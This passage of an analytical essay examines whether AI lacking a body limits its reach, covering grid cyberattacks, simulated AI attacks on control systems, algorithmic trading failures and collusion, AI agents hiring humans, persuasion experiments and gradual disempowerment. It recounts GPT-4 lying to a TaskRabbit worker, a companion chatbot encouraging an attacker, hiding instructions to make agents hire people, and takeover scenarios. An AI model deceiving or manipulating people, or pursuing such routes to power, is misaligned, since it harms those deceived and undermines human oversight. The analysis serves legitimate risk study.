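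Attacks on Ukraine's power grid support the same conclusion. In December 2015 hackers, whom Ukraine and Western governments have linked to Russia, cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later an attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers in Kyiv had also tried to create the conditions for lasting physical damage to equipment, but failed because of mistakes in their software. If he is right, experienced human attackers succeeded in the digital part of the attack but failed in the physical part.

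AI models have begun to succeed against this kind of target, but only in simulation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A simulated plant behaves as its designers expect, so the result doesn't show how well the model would cope with worn valves and undocumented repairs.

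The dependence objection has some force here, because AI runs on electricity. A system acting to keep itself running would have a reason to leave its own power supply alone, but that reason would not extend to a grid on another continent.

### Defenders, open models and repair crews

Defenders can use the same models. AISI had several of them search a copy of its own research platform for weaknesses over two weeks. The models found real ones, including an error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and staff fixed them. An organisation has an advantage because it can search its own systems before an attacker does. But it then has to install the repairs, which is slow in power stations and factories, where equipment often runs for decades and operators are reluctant to switch it off.

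Time is also short because open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are close behind closed ones. Anthropic could stop the 2025 campaign by closing accounts because the attackers were using a model on its servers. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves have no account to close. AISI found that the most capable open model it tested, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

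Physical damage is also easier to contain when people can reach the machines, because they can make repairs by hand that no program on a network could. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and restored power manually within hours. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

Recovery would take much longer if an attack destroyed equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to build and deliver. A country may cope with losing one or two, but it would not have enough repair crews and spare parts to fix dozens of sites at once. Such attacks have been rare partly because they require skilled labour. A team that spends months studying one utility can't study 50 others at the same time, although copies of a capable model could. So far, no publicly known cyberattack has caused lasting damage across a power grid,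 and an AI system that tried would still have to solve the physical problem that apparently defeated the attackers in Kyiv.

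## Financial markets and hired labour as ways to act without a body

The attackers in Kyiv tried to damage equipment by sending it bad commands. Software can affect physical things more easily through money, because people routinely move goods and do work for pay. When a bakery pays for flour, the payment itself changes only two bank balances, but a driver then loads a lorry because of it. Prices have wider effects. If wheat futures (contracts to buy or sell wheat later at a price fixed now) rise in price, farmers may plant more wheat and importers in poor countries may buy less.

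Orders, prices and payments are data, so a trading program is situated in a market much as a softbot is situated in a computer network. It receives prices, sends orders and then receives new prices. Banks and brokers have used such programs for decades, and two well-documented failures show how much damage even simple ones can do.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary.

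Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The crash then unfolded as follows:

1. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
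2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, bought some of the contracts. From 2:41 they sold aggressively to reduce their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
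4. At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The fall had meanwhile triggered automatic pauses in many firms' own trading systems. Each pause protected its firm, but together they removed buyers and sellers from the market for individual shares. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

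The fund's program did damage because it didn't take price or time into account. Heavy trading often means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the trading that afternoon came from firms passing contracts back and forth. The fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

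The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which fits the definition of structural risk. Deliberate manipulation may also have been a cause. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Economists still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

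### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and didn't retest it. When orders with the signal reached the missed server, the old function started and kept sending orders, because the count no longer stopped it.

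In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight acquired about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

According to the SEC (2013), Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once the faulty orders began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too. Staff could have disconnected the system, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so.

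According to the understanding objection, a confused system would fail and so do little harm, but in these two cases the failure caused the harm. Both were accidents, however, so they are only weak evidence that software could carry out a deliberate financial attack, which would have to keep working after exchanges and other traders responded.

### What trading halts can and cannot stop

The five-second pause in 2010 worked because it gave buyers time to return after the price had fallen so fast that they stayed away. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough, did not trigger because the fall did not reach the thresholds that applied at the time.

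In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The exchanges later replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (June 2026) describes a proposal to extend price bands to overnight trading, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and mistakes can move prices further.

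The market-wide thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Falls of 7% halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The exchanges were partly judging their own system, but the halts did start and end on time. They did not reverse the falls. The index closed down more than 7% on three of the four days, because investors were responding to real bad news.

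A halt also does little to stop a firm from trading far too much while prices stay within the limits. US rules therefore require brokers to set automatic limits on the orders they send. Knight broke this rule and paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under it. Halts and order limits have the advantage of applying to any trading program, regardless of how much it understands.

### Trading programs that learn

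The programs in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. Newer ones can learn from their own results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025) simulated a market to find out what several of them would learn when trading in the same market. Each simulated trader had private information about what an asset was worth. Trading heavily on this information moves the price and reveals it, so the traders earn more as a group if they all hold back. In a competitive market, each has a reason to trade more than the others.

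The traders used Q-learning, a simple method that gives every possible action a score and updates the score after each result:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + γ × best score available next)

Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and γ sets how much weight future profit gets. The traders learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

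Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In some markets the programs learned something like a threat. If the price suggested that somebody had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, which wiped out the profits and made holding back more profitable. In other markets the cause was a shared learning error. Suppose heavy trading has a score of 10 and cautious trading a score of 4, with α at 0.5. One unlucky heavy trade loses 30. Ignoring future profit, the score for heavy trading drops to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10. The program now trades cautiously, and once it stops experimenting it never tries heavy trading again, so the score is never corrected. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and their profits rise.

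In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point about the word, and it matters in competition law, which usually requires an agreement. But people who trade against these programs get worse prices with or without one. The more serious limit is that the study is a simulation. Yang (2025) points out in slides on the paper that the results describe Q-learning programs in an endlessly repeated trading game, after their behaviour has settled. Real markets change constantly and contain many kinds of trader.

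If such behaviour appeared in real markets, circuit breakers would not catch it, because the programs trade quietly and prices need not jump. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators want competitive and efficient markets as well as stable ones.

Financial authorities worry more about programs that all sell at once. Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is one in ten billion. If they all respond to the same signals in the same way, the chance is 10%. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 warned that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress, and suggested adapting circuit breakers in response.

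In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to increase it. Such a model would need only a profit target, so the drive objection does not rule out this risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities had only begun to monitor how financial firms use AI. The warnings are about what could happen, and neither body has attributed a financial crisis to AI.

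### Money in place of hands

The physical-reach objection is weaker if software can pay people to do physical work.

An early test came in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, gave the model a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the website for the model, so it did not hire the worker entirely by itself, but it did make up the excuse.

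By 2026 software could hire people directly. RentAHuman, a website launched that February, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks that were public on 20 February. Ninety-nine were posted through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The median payment was $25 per worker.

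The study shows that software can advertise for human help, but gives less evidence of how much help it gets. Workers could do more than nine in ten of the tasks remotely, and they had filled only a small share of the places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar also could not rule out that people were behind the automated accounts. They found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting in ways their users had not approved. They also describe how an attacker could get an agent to hire someone by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, but they did not observe this.

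### Identity, law, payment and refusal

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities. This goes too far, because workers must also agree to do the job, and the agent faces several other obstacles.

Banks check their customers' identities, and an AI system has no identity documents. An agent can use its owner's account instead, but this makes the owner easier to find. It can use cryptocurrency, although only 13 of the 303 tasks on RentAHuman were priced in it. It can also pay someone to pass the identity check. One listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

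AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot own money or sign a contract in their own name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* uses agency law, the rules on when one party answers for what another does on its behalf, to work out who is responsible for the hired worker's actions. This matters most after the harm, since a worker can deliver a parcel whether or not the contract is valid.

Payment records also help investigators more than they prevent harm. Fear of being traced may deter a human attacker or a worker, but if the drive objection is correct, an AI system has nothing of its own to lose and will not be deterred.

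The worker can stop the harm beforehand by refusing, but only if they realise what the job is for, and they may not. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said that men had hired them for what they believed was a television prank. The case shows that people can be deceived into a killing, but the men recruited and rehearsed the women in person, so it doesn't show that a written advertisement would be enough.

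Workers on RentAHuman had little information about who was hiring them. The site labelled the advertiser as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software channels. Better screening would help. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 tasks, only one of them wrongly. However, they tested the rules on the same tasks they had used to write them, and a careful advertiser could reword a task to avoid being flagged.

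Refusal becomes a stronger protection as a plan needs more workers. If each worker has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and telling the police, and they decide independently, a plan with 100 workers has an 87% chance of being reported (1 − 0.98^100). An agent could lower this risk by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces, but it would then have to fit the pieces together without seeing them. The physical-reach objection is therefore weak for plans that need only a single errand and stronger for those that require building a factory or running a secret laboratory.

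### Market disruption and catastrophe

The flash crash and the Knight failure moved billions of dollars, but neither was close to a catastrophe. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades from the 2010 flash crash. Much of what Knight lost went to other traders, and the company merged with a competitor the following year. Financial harm is easier to undo than physical harm because much of it consists of records that people can correct, and a crash leaves farms, factories and skills intact.

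A market crash becomes more dangerous when it spreads to lending and payments. A stock exchange can close for a few days with limited harm, but shops, employers and hospitals cannot go for long without a way to pay. In 2008 losses on mortgages made banks afraid to lend to one another, and millions of people lost their jobs or homes before governments and central banks restored confidence. An AI-driven crisis could follow the same course without any system having a body, and a longer one that stopped countries paying for food or medicine could kill many people. But it would have to outlast trading halts, emergency loans and government intervention, and human extinction would require more than a financial collapse.

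## Whether lacking a bodily presence limits AI persuasion

Software with no money may still be able to talk people into doing things. A persuasive system could win votes, donations or favours, or reassure a hired worker who was about to refuse a job.

People do much of their persuading face to face, where they can smile, notice a frown and make it awkward to say no. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that a system without a face will persuade many people of anything important.

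### Asking in person and asking by email

Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire. Some students asked in person and others by email, using nearly the same script. On average, 7.15 out of ten people agreed in person and 0.21 out of ten agreed by email, so asking in person was 34 times as successful. Both groups of students had predicted that about five people would agree.

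The ratio of 34 is fragile because only about four of the 190 people emailed filled in the questionnaire. If six had, the ratio would have been about 23. The 34 also combines two effects of being there in person, because a stranger standing in front of you is hard to ignore and may also be more convincing once you are listening.

A second experiment comes closer to separating them. People who had already agreed to answer a questionnaire for $1 were asked to proofread a document as well, for no extra pay. In person, 5.43 out of seven agreed, about 2.2 times the 2.43 out of seven who agreed by email. The comparison is imperfect because only 44 of the 210 people who got an email completed the paid questionnaire, and they may have been unusually helpful. But it suggests that much of the original gap came from people who never answered.

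People in the second experiment also trusted the requester more and felt more empathy when asked in person. Roghanizad and Bohns think requesters know they are honest and forget how suspicious an email from a stranger looks.

Reynolds (2022) reports in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* that the same researchers later compared more ways of asking, this time with friends. Asking face to face worked better than video calls, phone calls or recorded messages. In a separate experiment, video and phone calls worked better than email. Reynolds gives no figures for the size of these differences, but some of the advantage of face-to-face requests over email comes from a live voice, which AI can produce without being in the room.

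### What canvassers achieve at the door

Political campaigns offer a test of bodily presence outside the university. J-PAL, a research centre, summarises six American experiments in which canvassers went door to door encouraging people to vote in local elections. Turnout rose by 7.1 percentage points among the people they spoke to. An ordinary mailed reminder typically adds well under one point.

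However, the canvassers reached only 14% to 45% of households, depending on the city, so the average effect across everyone they tried to reach was roughly one to three points (7.1 × 0.14 and 7.1 × 0.45). The effect also depends on the election. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which reanalyses 240 American field experiments, finds that canvassing, calls, texts and letters have effects 33% to 76% smaller in midterm and presidential elections, when voters are already hearing from many campaigns.

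Getting people to vote is also different from changing their minds. Most experiments in American general elections have found that contact from a campaign, in person or otherwise, has little or no effect on which candidate people choose. Long conversations can do more. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers listened without judging and asked people to recall times when others had treated them unfairly, a method called deep canvassing.

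### A robot in the room

Robots allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can show people the same machine in the room or on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared robots with agents on screens. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more favourably, when they were in the room. Li compared the direction of the results rather than combining their sizes, so we can't tell from the survey how large the advantage is.

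In one such experiment, reported in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with the help of a humanoid robot. They greeted and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on live video, but they were more willing to carry out an unusual request when it was in the room.

Li also found that people responded no differently to a real robot than to an animated character when both appeared on a screen, so a body that isn't in the room seems to add nothing. By the same reasoning, a human fundraiser who types messages to a stranger gives up much of the benefit of having a body, so typed conversations are a poor test of how much physical presence helps people persuade.

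### Understanding as something two people do together

The enactive view of the mind, which treats perceiving as a kind of acting, offers a reason why bodily presence might matter. It holds that living things engage in "sense-making", treating parts of the world as good or bad for keeping themselves going. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, extend this idea to meetings between two people, in which each adjusts to the other's movements and words and the encounter can develop in ways that neither controls. An adult and a child walking together, for instance, settle into a shared pace because the adult slows down and the child skips a step now and then. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that people generate and change meaning through this kind of adjustment. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* lists what the adjustment involves, including gestures, facial and vocal expression,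 and "bodily resonance".

This theory concerns how people understand each other, and it doesn't predict how much harder persuasion is without a body. A chatbot has no face or gestures, and according to the theory nothing matters to it, so people might find it a poor partner and be hard for it to influence. But persuasion doesn't always require mutual understanding. An advertising poster, for example, can persuade people to buy soap.

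De Jaegher and Di Paolo also discuss an experiment that makes physical presence look less essential. A mother and her baby interacted through live television monitors. When researchers replaced the live video with a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier, the baby became very upset. The face and voice were the same, but the mother no longer responded to what the baby was doing. Her live responses had therefore mattered to the baby even through a screen. A chatbot also responds to what its user has just written, though only in words.

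### Experiments with AI persuaders

The main experiments comparing AI with human persuaders have had both communicate by typed text. They test whether AI can argue as well as people who are typing, but do not test how it compares with someone in the room.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with human opponents. The 95% confidence interval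 is wide, from 26% to 161%.

Without the personal facts, GPT-4's advantage in the working paper was 21%, too small to distinguish from chance. The human opponents were ordinary paid participants, not trained debaters. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions straight after each debate, so their result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study without human persuaders. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

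A conversation with AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word AI-written message. This fits the idea that responsiveness matters, although a conversation also gives people more time and more arguments. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, personal facts added less than half a point on average, much less than in Salvi and colleagues' debates. The most effective instruction, to offer plenty of facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing, the method that had worked on doorsteps in Miami, were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. A technique built on sympathetic listening may work much less well in text, or models may be bad at it.

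### Champions and canvassers at a keyboard

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far, with four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, an AI or a human persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions of the kind debaters might meet in a competition. Participants did not know in advance whether their persuader was an AI or a human.

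The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Another group had done well in an online persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants. The typical professional canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. The top performers among these experts could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
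|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted about a non-political topic. AI's lead in every row is large enough to rule out chance. Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not clearly improve their results.

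In the fourth experiment, people had a typed conversation with AI or one of 18 canvassers, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established.

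This was still a small gift from money that people had just received. The canvassers also had to persuade by typing, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat them on a doorstep.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

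### Speed instead of presence

AI's lead seems to come mostly from how fast it writes. The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when writing at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across groups, the number of claims predicted how much opinions changed. The accuracy of the claims mattered surprisingly little, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up. The earlier study had found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

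These findings weaken one version of the understanding objection, that a system needs bodily experience to influence people. The AI matched experienced debaters even at human speed. It may not have understood its arguments as the debaters understood theirs, but its readers could supply the understanding, as the islander A does with the octopus's messages in Bender and Koller's story.

But if the AI's lead comes from speed, it may shrink when people talk aloud. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150, so a canvasser at the door can make several times as many points as one at a keyboard. An AI with a voice would communicate in a more engaging way, but it would lose some of its advantage because it would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. Experiments that compare spoken AI with people in the same room would test this better than more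 typed debates.

Presence may matter less for changing people's opinions than for getting favours from them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and that adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Someone who proofreads a stranger's document because it is awkward to refuse has done the favour whatever they think privately, but a change of opinion has to last after the other person has gone.

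### Getting people to listen

Everyone in the AI experiments had already agreed to take part, and most were paid. The experiments therefore don't test whether an AI can reach people and get their attention, which is where Roghanizad and Bohns's students had the most trouble by email.

Software faces other obstacles to persuading people. Online services can require people to prove who they are before sending messages, and users can block unwanted accounts. People may also learn to ignore arguments they recognise as AI-written, though the evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

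American political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly already use AI to answer voters who reply. Covert influence operations reportedly do the same. These reports don't show how many voters keep talking or change their minds.

### The dispute over mass effects

Many sceptics accept that AI can change minds in a conversation but doubt that it will change the opinions of a whole country. People have little time for politics and already hold views about it, and rival campaigns compete for their attention. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scarce attention may be the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, information-packed conversations that work best are also the ones people are least likely to choose in everyday life.

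The limit is easy to see with some arithmetic. Leaving aside any effects on people who didn't take part, the average change in a population is:

average change = share of people who have the conversation × average change among them

If 5% of adults had one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points at first (0.05 × 12.9) and by about 0.1 points after ten months (0.05 × 1.9). These figures are probably too high, because they hold only if people who avoid political discussions respond like volunteers in a paid study and nobody argues for the other side.

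If half of all adults had such a conversation, the lasting change would be nearly one point. That could matter in a close contest, although a change on an opinion scale doesn't translate directly into votes. Audience size makes a bigger difference here than any likely gain in the AI's skill. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a similar argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital campaigns.

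The main reply is that AI developers already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and these conversations can change their views. A company that gave its chatbot a slight political slant would reach them without sending any unsolicited messages. In that case, the power would belong to whoever controlled the chatbot, even if all its users had equal access to it.

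Nobody yet knows what years of such conversations would do. The 2026 experiments measured only the effects of isolated conversations. A chatbot that returned to the same point every week might keep an opinion from fading, or people might stop noticing the repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future research.

### Companions and synthetic voices

Companion chatbots such as Replika weaken the attention argument further. They play the part of a friend or romantic partner, and their users come back because they enjoy the conversation. The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. A message from someone we know and trust can be much more effective, and some users trust their companion chatbots deeply.

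On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion, a chatbot that encouraged him when he described his plan. The case shows that a person who has a motive and can physically act on it can take a chatbot's encouragement seriously when planning violence. It doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his actions, because he was mentally ill at the time and had thought about an attack before he began using the app.

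We have better evidence that people become attached to chatbots than that chatbots persuade them. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But lonely people may have chosen to use it more, and the trial did not test whether it could change anyone's political views. The claim that AI companions will be unusually persuasive is therefore plausible, but it rests mostly on what we know about human relationships.

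Synthetic voices and faces can also imitate some of what presence provides. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters. The employee had been suspicious of an email asking for a secret transaction, but then joined a video call in which AI-generated images and voices imitated colleagues. People planned the fraud, and it depended on trust that the real colleagues had earned. Still, the fake faces and voices overcame the doubts about the email that Roghanizad and Bohns would have expected.

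### When numbers can make up for presence

Presence is most useful for getting a busy stranger to respond and trust the person asking. At the success rates in Roghanizad and Bohns's first experiment, a student who asks ten strangers in person gets about seven to agree. The student would have to send about 340 emails to get the same number. Few students would send that many, but software can do it in minutes unless a filter or an account limit stops it. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had spent much of a career holding 10,000 conversations, whereas copies of a model could hold that many at once.

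Contacting many people is enough when it doesn't matter which of them agree. A fraudster needs only a few victims and an extremist group only a few recruits, so either can accept a response rate of 2%. The same is true of an AI system looking for someone to run an errand.

Sending many messages helps much less when a plan needs a majority than when it needs only a few people. If a town has 10,000 people and 2% of them respond to messages, the persuader gets 200 people, and contacting the others again may only annoy them. Extra messages help least when a plan needs one particular person, such as the engineer on duty at a reservoir. She may have ignored the first email because it looked suspicious, and hundreds more would make it look worse. A trusted colleague who walked into her office would have a much better chance. Lacking a body is therefore a real disadvantage for an AI that has to win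 over a specific stranger.

However, some of the people whose decisions matter most already use AI at work, including engineers who read the output of the AI systems they supervise every day and officials who draft advice with chatbots. A system trying to influence them would already have their attention and would not need to appear in person. The experiments give only indirect evidence about how well this would work, since they tested members of the public on policy questions, not specialists on their own work. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

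## Gradual delegation of decisions to AI

Officials and engineers who take advice from AI may start leaving whole decisions to it, even if no system has tried to persuade them to. A bank that lets a program reject loan applications has done this on a small scale, and it can return those decisions to staff if customers complain. If organisations everywhere did the same, people could eventually have little influence over the economy, culture or the state, an outcome called gradual disempowerment. Each decision to delegate might make sense to whoever made it, as is typical of structural risk.

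### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin with why companies and governments serve ordinary people. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. A factory owner has to pay enough for staff to turn up. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens are healthy and employed, and a dictator who doesn't feed his soldiers may soon lose his army. This dependence gives people some protection even where elections are a sham.

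Slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
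4. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. AI also follows existing incentives more effectively, including those that already harm people.
5. Lost influence in one area speeds up the loss in the others.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

Competition drives the third step. Suppose two freight companies use the same AI to plan their routes. One has a manager approve each change, which takes an hour, and the other lets the AI make changes immediately. If the managers rarely catch a mistake, the second company delivers sooner and for less money. The first then has to stop requiring approval or lose customers, even though nobody at either company wanted people to have less say.

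The fifth step is meant to explain why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. A company that has replaced most of its staff can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters who want such limits. AI may also write much of the news and entertainment that shapes what those voters think. People would therefore be losing influence over politics and culture, which they would normally use to protect their economic position.

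The argument also covers culture. In the past, a culture that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AI did the work and produced the culture, ideas that harmed people could spread without this check. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this point but disputes much of the rest of the argument.

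### Christiano's earlier version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). His first scenario depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. A police force, for example, can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. AI that improves by trial and error will find many more ways to hit a measured target, and Christiano expects more and more of these ways to miss the target's purpose. The police would maintain a false sense of security. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

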